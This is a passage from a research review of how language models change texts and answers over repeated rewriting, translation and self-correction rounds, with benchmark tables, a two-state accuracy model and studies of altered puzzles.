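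The damage depended heavily on the language. When news articles were translated through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts more than four times as fast as through French, and Mistral 7B more than five times as fast. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Rephrasing in English also removed facts. In chains that started from 30 news articles, accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds, with no clear sign of leveling off.

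A text can lose facts without moving toward a prior. The change from pounds to dollars looks like a pull toward the more familiar currency, but the explosion could be a random error that later rounds preserved. Counting how many original claims remain cannot distinguish random errors from a pull toward a prior. To do that, researchers would have to check whether errors from many different documents lean in the same direction.

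*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports a case in which repeated rewriting pulled outputs toward priors rather than truth. The study tracked how certain claims sounded as models repeatedly rewrote their own texts. In medical texts, one Claude 4.5 model overstated certainty at a rate of 20% after one round and 40% after five. Changes toward less certainty stayed below 15% for four of the five models tested and did not build up. These changes in wording affect accuracy as well as style, because saying that a drug helps is a different claim from saying that it "may" help.

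### Errors in long documents

The models in the translation study were small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters. Larger models lose less, but still a good deal over long tasks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Every edit came with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference from the original is damage.

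Each edit was a fresh call that received the current version of the document and some files on related topics that the edit did not require. A program for each type of document scored how closely the content matched the original. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would lower the score, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms would not. The table gives the average percentage of content that survived for six of the models.

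| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, about half of the content survived 20 edits. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, which makes them easy for a user to miss. A short test can also miss differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about equally well after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

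The losses slowed as the chains went on. If every pair of edits had done as much proportional damage as the first, Claude 4.6 Opus would have ended at 55% instead of 73%. This may be because the averages combine documents that degrade early with documents that barely degrade at all. For example, 17 of the 19 models preserved nearly all of the Python code to the end.

The study shows that a capable model can damage a document while following precise instructions, and that later calls do not reliably repair the damage. This is not a refinement loop in the usual sense, because nobody asked the models to improve the documents and the instructions changed between edits. The study also measured only the distance from the original, so it does not show a pull toward anything.

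The task probably explains much of the contrast with Wu and colleagues' abstracts. GPT-5.5 could leave any sentence of a short abstract alone, while the models in the document study had to reorganise several thousand tokens and then put everything back. Low losses on the abstracts are therefore weak evidence about losses on the documents.

### Tighter instructions and lower temperatures

Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts and found that the more restrictive ones preserved more facts and more of the wording. This agrees with Perez and colleagues, who found stronger attraction under looser instructions. But asking for variety does not necessarily prevent repetition. When Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to vary its grammar and syntax, the score for the two-step cycle fell only from 0.80 to 0.67.

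Giving models tools did not protect documents either. Laban and colleagues let four models read and write files and run code, so the models could have changed only the necessary lines. They mostly rewrote whole files instead of making changes with code. All four did worse with tools than without, by an average of six percentage points after 20 edits. The researchers used a basic set-up and note that a better one might help.

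Lower temperatures mainly make texts settle sooner. In the rephrasing experiments of *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, chains at temperature 0 usually fell into a fixed sentence or a short cycle after a few steps, while chains with random sampling often produced new sentences throughout the 50 rounds. Perez and colleagues found that higher temperatures strengthened the attractors for Llama 3 8B when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued one, perhaps because that task already left it free to write almost anything.

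Temperature mattered less for the captioning loops. Higher temperatures made the captions vary more from round to round, but the runs ended in much the same motifs at all seven settings. However, only the captioning model's temperature varied, and the image generator added its own randomness at every step.

In repeated translation through French at a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, whereas at temperature 1 it kept falling. Later rounds at the low temperature did not correct the errors from the first two.

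## What repeated revision does to accuracy

Rewriting tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so researchers measure how far a text has moved from its source. When a revision loop repeats a question with a known answer, they can grade the model's answer after each round to see whether it has improved.

### Better liked, but no better at mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tested their loop on seven tasks, with up to four rounds of critique and revision. Some tasks had an automatic score, such as the share of problems solved. For others, people or GPT-4 compared the refined output with the model's one-step output. The table gives the results for GPT-4 in per cent.

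| Task | What the score measures | One step | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | Judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
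| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two figures for conversation add up to 100 because they are shares of the same comparisons. Judges chose the refined reply about three times out of four, but that share does not measure how much better the reply was. They may also have rewarded a more engaging style, whereas the mathematics score depends only on the final number.

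ChatGPT's critique of 94% of the math problems was that everything looked good, so the loop had little feedback to act on. The gain in accuracy rose to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

Other early studies did report large gains on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of these studies had used the answer key to end the loop as soon as the model gave the right answer.

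Huang and colleagues ran such loops with and without the answer key on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). In each round, the model reviewed its last answer and then answered the question again with the review in the prompt.

| Model | Test | First answer | With the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
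|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, so small differences in its accuracy are weak evidence. Still, revising without the answer key did not improve on the accuracy of the first answers in any of the twelve results.

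With the key, accuracy cannot fall, because the loop revises only wrong answers. The key also rules out each wrong choice, which leaves four of the five options on a CommonSenseQA question after the first attempt. Two rounds of guessing among the remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved after one round of revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking for a review pushes the model to choose a different option. They tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and all three lowered both models' accuracy on CommonSenseQA and GSM8K. Llama 2 initially solved 62.0% of the GSM8K problems, but after one round it solved between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the prompt.

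### Gains that repaired a weak first prompt

Revision can also look useful because the first prompt was poor. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67% on a task that involves writing a sentence with many given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the critique prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

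The same problem probably affects the gain that Zhang reports for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 81.6% on a sample of GSM8K problems without revision. Revision in Zhang's experiment seems to have recovered some of the accuracy lost to an unsuitable first prompt or answer format.

A fair comparison also has to account for the number of model calls. One round of Huang and colleagues' procedure takes three. Using three calls to answer each GSM8K problem three times and take a majority vote raised the accuracy of a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%. Voting over nine answers raised it to 88.2%. Voting picks the model's most frequent answer, so the gain comes from the distribution of first-pass answers, without any critique.

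### Right and wrong as the states of a chain

The same net change in accuracy can come from different numbers of corrected and spoiled answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the loop may have corrected between 0 and 9 answers, since only nine were wrong at first. It must therefore have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers.

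Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the two kinds of change with two probabilities. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after one round of revision. The critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. The right answers after a round are those that survived plus those that the round fixed:

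Accₜ = CL × Accₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

This is the two-state chain of iterated learning with "right" and "wrong" in place of the two hypotheses. Its long-run accuracy is

limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance by the second eigenvalue, here CL − CS, so after t rounds

Accₜ = limit − (CL − CS)ᵗ × (limit − Acc₀)

In iterated learning, the transition probabilities follow from a prior and a likelihood, whereas Yang and colleagues measure theirs. Their model can therefore describe a loop that is not Bayesian, and its limit need not be a prior. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same chain to work out when further rounds are worth running.

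If CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.20, accuracy approaches a limit of 0.20/0.25, or 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

| Round | Accuracy from a start at 0.60 | Accuracy from a start at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 0.824 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The limit is a lower bound for a loop that starts above it, although Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound. At an accuracy of 0.90, a round of revision corrects a fifth of the wrong answers, which raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, but it also changes a twentieth of the right answers to wrong ones, which lowers it by 4.5.

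A round improves accuracy only if

CS > (1 − CL) × Acc / (1 − Acc)

Reitich notes that a model that starts at 75% accuracy improves only if it fixes wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. At 95%, the ratio has to exceed 19. Two of Zhang's results show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model made 19% of its right answers wrong, compared with 5% for the larger one. But the smaller model started very low and gained 25.5 points, while the larger one started at 89% and lost 1.1.

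### Predicting later rounds from the first

Yang and colleagues measured CL and CS in a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and then ran the five rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and factual questions, though not in all 64 combinations. The revision prompt repeated the question and included only the latest answer.

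The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. The evidence comes from the four rounds after the first, because the equation for one round is true by definition. Yang and colleagues also judged the fit from plotted curves, so it is hard to say how large the errors were.

In a stricter test, the researchers replaced Llama 3 8B's first answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, so that accuracy began at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value from all six starts. This is good evidence that the accuracy the loop converges to doesn't depend on the accuracy of its first answers, as expected from the theorem about Bayesian learners.

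The level at which accuracy settles depends on the revision prompt as well as on the model and the questions. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell over successive rounds toward a limit below its initial accuracy. If revision only revealed the model's first-pass distribution of answers, the wording of the revision prompt should not have affected that limit.

The model also explains why loops with an answer key do so well. The key sets CL to 1, so the limit is 100% for any CS above zero, however poor the critique. When Yang and colleagues protected right answers in this way, accuracy climbed toward 100%, as the model predicts.

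### Revision compared with a fresh answer

If a loop only returned a model to its first-pass distribution, average accuracy would stay the same, and the limit in Yang and colleagues' model would equal the starting accuracy. A measured gain or loss is therefore evidence that revision has an effect that asking again would not. That effect may come from the critique, but it may also come from clearer instructions or extra room to reason.

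The two rates can mislead when read separately. Suppose a model ignores its draft and answers afresh every time, with a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 25% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is always 60%. It gets 80% of its right answers right again (CL) because most of them are to the easy questions, and it fixes only 29% of its wrong answers (CS) because most of those are to the hard ones. These rates make the model seem to recognise and keep its right answers, although it never reads its drafts. The limit, 0.29/(0.20 + 0.29), is about 0.60, which correctly shows that accuracy stays where it started.

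Unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret than a gain or a loss, because revision may have left the answers alone or fixed as many as it spoiled. In Zhang's experiments, OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, because the procedure kept practically every answer as it was. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the reasoning model o3-mini on the Game of 24, in which a player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Accuracy was also the same before and after a round of revision, but the revision fixed the answers to 11.2% of the problems and spoiled the answers to another 11.2%. Of the two results, only o3-mini's looks like that of a model drawing fresh answers.

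Even these counts can hide changes in accuracy on individual questions. For example, a model might start with a 70% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If revision makes it always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, average accuracy stays at 50%, even though its chance of being right has changed on every question. To detect this, researchers would have to run the loop many times on each question.

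For the same reason, average rates may not apply to a different mixture of questions. In Reitich's tests with arithmetic problems of varying complexity, rates pooled over all the problems could give inaccurate predictions when the mixture changed. Using separate rates for each level of complexity reduced the average error.

### The record with newer models

Later studies found more gains than Huang and colleagues did, especially where first answers were often wrong. Tie and colleagues built CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares eleven correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Madaan and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on harder mathematics problems and 1.1 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion, a method in which the model writes itself feedback after each attempt, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points when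 it ran without outside tools.

The same caution about first prompts applies to the gains. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, slightly more than revision did. The largest gain, 22.1 points, was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. First answers there averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options. Many of those answers may have been unusable and therefore easy to improve.

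CorrectBench also includes separate rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its draft. The table combines these rates with Claude's ordinary accuracy, but the combination is only illustrative because the answers Claude revised came from several models.

| Test | Share of wrong answers fixed | Share of right answers spoiled | Claude's accuracy without revision | Limit implied by the rates |
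|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 32% | 80% |
| AQUA (algebra word problems) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88% | 89% |

Tie and colleagues correctly conclude from the rates that self-correction fixes many errors and causes few. But Claude's initial accuracy on AQUA and HotpotQA is already close to the maximum, so fixing half of its wrong answers on HotpotQA would barely change its accuracy.

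*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested one round of revision on five newer models at temperature 0. In one task, SAT, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. The other tasks included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The study's counts of changed answers imply the following rates and limits.

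| Model and test | First answer | After one round | CL | CS | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0% | 42.8% | 0.92 | 0.11 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 88% |
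| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 0.73 | 0.16 | 37% |

The SAT results are the clearest evidence against the claim that revision merely returns a model to its first answers. Without outside help, all five models improved significantly and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. Simply asking the same question again would have changed little, because the models ran at temperature 0. But the study did not compare revision with using the extra call for a longer first attempt, so it does not show that revision was the best use of that call.

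On HLE, by contrast, Claude Haiku kept only 23% of its right answers. It had answered only 11% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, so many of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. Its second answers were not much better than its first, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results would probably be similar if the model had guessed again.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that one round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations. Losses were most common on BoolQ, where 20 of 28 models did worse. Zhang also had 11 of the models revise the same first answers on BoolQ under five different instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction reduced it least, while instructions that pushed the model harder to change its answer made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

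Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have less to gain from revision because they often check their work during the first attempt. In *CorrectBench*'s tests, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, changed little after the first answer on most datasets. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists over several rounds, also found small changes when models revised without feedback. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B gained 1.4 points, while o1 lost 0.2 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models what to fix, some reached nearly perfect scores by the fifth round.

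### After the first round

Most gains come early. In the tests by Madaan and colleagues, the average score for making code faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then only to 28.8 by the third. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising beyond one or two rounds and often fluctuated slightly. Both results are compatible with a chain approaching its limit.

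Other curves do not follow this pattern. Wan and colleagues applied the method of Madaan and colleagues to two reasoning models. The tests included the Game of 24, chess positions with a checkmate in one move, and AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | Test | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Game of 24 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 89.8 |
| o3-mini | Checkmate in one | 34.7 | 20.0 | 25.3 |
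| o3-mini | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Game of 24 | 84.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Checkmate in one | 17.3 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 63.3 |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The fall on the Game of 24 is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Another revision method lowered o3-mini's accuracy on the same task from 86.7% to 0%, which suggests that changes in answer format may account for some of the losses.

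Yang and colleagues' equation, applied to DeepSeek-R1's first-round results on the Game of 24, predicts 45% accuracy after the second round, but the actual accuracy was 36%. The model fixed a third of its wrong answers in the first round but only 4% in the second.

Wan and colleagues also tested their own method, in which the model describes the problem's variables and constraints before it answers again. One round raised o3-mini's average accuracy from 73% to 78%. When the task was to sort words alphabetically, the first round raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5 7B from 14% to 66%, but accuracy then fell to 61%, 54%, 45% and 35% over the next four rounds. A loop with a constant CL and CS could not produce this rise and fall, because accuracy moves in only one direction when CL is greater than CS and jumps back and forth across the limit when CL is smaller. The share of wrong answers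 that the model fixed fell from 67% in the first round to 15% in the second and stayed below 10% after that.

A mixture of questions can produce such a rise and fall even if the rates for each question never change. Suppose accuracy on half of the questions starts at 40% and rises toward 90%, closing four-fifths of the remaining gap each round. On the other half, it starts at 80% and falls toward 30%, closing a tenth of the gap each round. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 79% in two rounds, then falls back toward 60%. Someone who stopped after two rounds would see a large improvement and miss the slow losses. The word-sorting data do not show whether this happened there, since the rates could also have changed as the answers grew stranger or the format drifted.

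*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why the remaining errors are hard to fix. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and a Claude model 61%, while a DeepSeek model levelled off at about 20% after the first round. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, whose errors more often came from setting up the problem incorrectly. On this account, stronger models gain less from repeated revision because their first attempts already avoid the mistakes that revision would catch. However, correction rates don't count the right answers that a model changes to wrong ones, so they cannot show whether the three rounds raised accuracy.

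## Questions whose familiar answer is wrong

On most benchmark questions, the answer a model is most likely to give is also the right one. A loop that only strengthened familiar answers would therefore raise accuracy over several rounds, just as a loop that favored correct answers would. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions whose familiar answer is wrong.

### A puzzle with one number changed

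*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, because the other two colours would then both have a count of zero, making the difference between them zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3, and the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, so none of them can reach zero.

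Malek and colleagues then changed the number of purple chameleons to 15. Now the answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

Suppose a model's first draft says no and repeats the familiar argument. A reviser that recalculates the differences will find, without any outside information, that 15 − 15 is already zero, so the argument fails. A reviser that judges the draft by how closely it resembles the well-known solution will approve it.

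The table shows three hypothetical loops for a model whose first answer is correct 90% of the time on the original question and 40% of the time on the altered version. In the first loop, the model answers from scratch each round. In the second, it switches from an unfamiliar answer to the familiar one 20% of the time, and from the familiar answer to an unfamiliar one 1% of the time. In the third, it corrects 20% of wrong answers and changes 1% of right answers to wrong ones.

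| Loop | Version | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers afresh | Original | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers afresh | Altered | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Favours the familiar answer | Original | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Favours the familiar answer | Altered | 40% | 33% | 27% | 22% | 5% |
| Favours the right answer | Original | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
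| Favours the right answer | Altered | 40% | 52% | 61% | 68% | 95% |

On the original puzzle, the loop that favours familiar answers gives the same results as the loop that favours right ones. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were like the altered puzzle and the rest like the original, the loop that favours familiar answers would still raise overall accuracy from 87.5% to 89.1% in three rounds.

### Probable and improbable answers

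Language models do better when the correct output is probable text, even on mechanical tasks where probability should not matter. In one task from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to swap each article in a word sequence with the word before it. Both were more accurate when the result was an ordinary sentence rather than an unlikely string of words. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 also decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was not.

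Training a model to reason reduced the problem but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the cipher task. Its accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It did much better than older models on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, where it scored 99.9%.

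McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Generation itself may favour probable text, or the model may compare several lines of reasoning and rate those with probable answers as more plausible. The second cause would matter more for refinement, because the loop would then select familiar answers.

### Altered riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered 30 riddles and 30 altered versions that needed no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

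The nine models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, no model used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation.

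Malek and colleagues also tested reasoning models, using 97 puzzles and versions altered to make them trivial. GPT-4o fell from 75% on the originals to 20% on the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94% to 63%, and o3 from 88% to 74%. Some correct answers were reached by wrong reasoning. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 answered yes because the usual proof of impossibility no longer applied, and never mentioned pairing purple with yellow.

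For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers added a version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
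| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better after the rewording, so resemblance to the famous puzzle caused at least some of the errors. On this smaller set, o3 did no worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals.

### Longer reasoning can make it worse

The reasoning models in these tests generally did better than the others on altered puzzles, but the two groups differ in more than how long they reason. The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash are more closely matched, and the reasoning version did worse.

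Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared short and long reasoning in Qwen3 32B. They added unusual conditions that changed the answers to 34 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Then they cut off the reasoning after a set number of tokens and made the model answer.

| Limit on reasoning | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
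| 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| 6,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| No cut-off | 72.8% | 29.6% |

More reasoning raised accuracy on the original problems and lowered it on the altered ones, as happened in the invented loop that favours familiar answers. The altered problems may be easier, which would explain why short attempts were often enough, but not why longer ones did worse. With 34 problems, each figure is uncertain by about six to eight points. An error in the answer key could also make careful reasoning look wrong, although an annotator checked every problem.

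The models' reasoning shows them changing or dismissing the altered conditions. One puzzle about breeding rabbits said the first pair was permanently infertile. A reasoning model changed this to temporarily infertile, which restored the famous problem whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence. In other cases, models dismissed a condition as a typo. Jang and colleagues tested three notes meant to prevent such misreadings. When they added one of these notes, Qwen3's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%.

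The effect did not appear in every model. On 80 altered puzzles, long reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 73% to 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% with or without it. The 80 puzzles came from only ten basic ideas, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent puzzles would.

### Second looks that help

Models often have the knowledge they need to reject a familiar answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a plain prompt, it never recommended driving in 20 attempts, although the car has to be at the car wash. When the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked raised accuracy to only 30%. This small test used one question, but it suggests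 that a second pass could help without new facts if it made the model state the goal.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request included distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and avoided the trap in 55% of cases. These results overstate everyday failure because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had got wrong.

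GLM-5.1 recognised the obstacle but still went along with the request in 44% of cases, and it refused for the right reason in only 27%. In follow-up tests on such cases, four models each gave the right response more than 90% of the time when they were told the obstacle outright, or were asked about the relevant fact without the original request. A mild hint to consider feasibility was enough for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2 to exceed 90%.

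A general instruction to check feasibility first also substantially improved results for the two models that received it. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so the results do not show whether the instruction would make models object to feasible requests.

Models can also catch a misread condition halfway through an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' solutions and let the models continue. Every model corrected some of the errors. In one response, the model corrected a discount from 50% to the 30% given in the problem. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than a familiar one because the model has no particular tendency to produce it.

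### When a text contradicts what the model knows

Studies of knowledge conflict give a model a document that contradicts the facts stored in its weights. A draft in a revision loop is also supplied text. A model that relies more on supplied text may keep a wrong draft, while one that relies more on its stored knowledge may replace an unfamiliar right answer with a familiar wrong one.

When a passage contradicts what a model has learned, the model may keep its stored answer or follow the passage, depending on the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies with very different results. When Longpre and colleagues swapped names in a passage, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues supplied a fluent passage supporting a false answer, models followed it 96% of the time. In a later study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it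 should have answered from its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

Models often make the opposite error too. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when the correct response contradicted its stored knowledge, except on tasks that required no knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that passages were less likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or are in dispute, which is where models most need correction.

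These findings suggest that a refinement loop could keep a fluent wrong draft even where the model's prior favours the right answer. Drift toward the prior is therefore only one way a loop can end with a wrong answer.

### Changes of belief that nobody should be able to predict

The Martingale Score, the slope that He and colleagues used to detect belief entrenchment, does not require an answer key. It should be zero because a rational reasoner's expected change of belief is zero. If a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.7 but expects further thought to raise it to 0.8 on average, it should already assign 0.8.

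He and colleagues usually found positive slopes, but in the same experiments beliefs still moved slightly closer to the correct answer on average. Models can become more entrenched and still improve if they start on the right side of most questions, which is the same difficulty that ordinary benchmarks pose.

Altered riddles would help, but they change what a rational reasoner should do. The expected change in its belief is zero only when averaged over all the cases it considers possible, weighted by probability. In the two-hypothesis example, belief in h₂ starts at 0.2. One datum raises it to 0.63 on average when h₂ is true and lowers it to 0.09 when h₁ is true, so the weighted average is still 0.2. Selecting only questions whose familiar answer is wrong is like looking only at cases where h₂ is true. On those questions, belief in the familiar answer should fall. If the average change were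 zero, the reasoning would have gained nothing from the altered condition.

### An experiment that could decide

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds of refinement while the wording improves. No published experiment seems to have tested this by running several rounds on both altered riddles and their originals.

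Tao and colleagues came closest to testing this, with up to five passes on a multiple-choice mathematics task. Any gain came almost entirely from the first revision. After that revision, all five models' explanations were also closer to the average of their fresh explanations, whereas people's moved slightly away from the corresponding human average. Another fresh answer would be no closer on average, so this hints at a pull toward the typical. But DeepSeek-R1, which moved the most, was right about 95% of the time before revising, so its typical answer was usually correct.

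A decisive experiment could take 100 famous puzzles and use three versions of each: the original, an altered version, and the altered version in a new setting. It should focus on altered puzzles that the model gets right only some of the time. The researchers would have to use a separate set of trial answers to choose these puzzles, because chance successes and failures would otherwise distort the starting accuracy.

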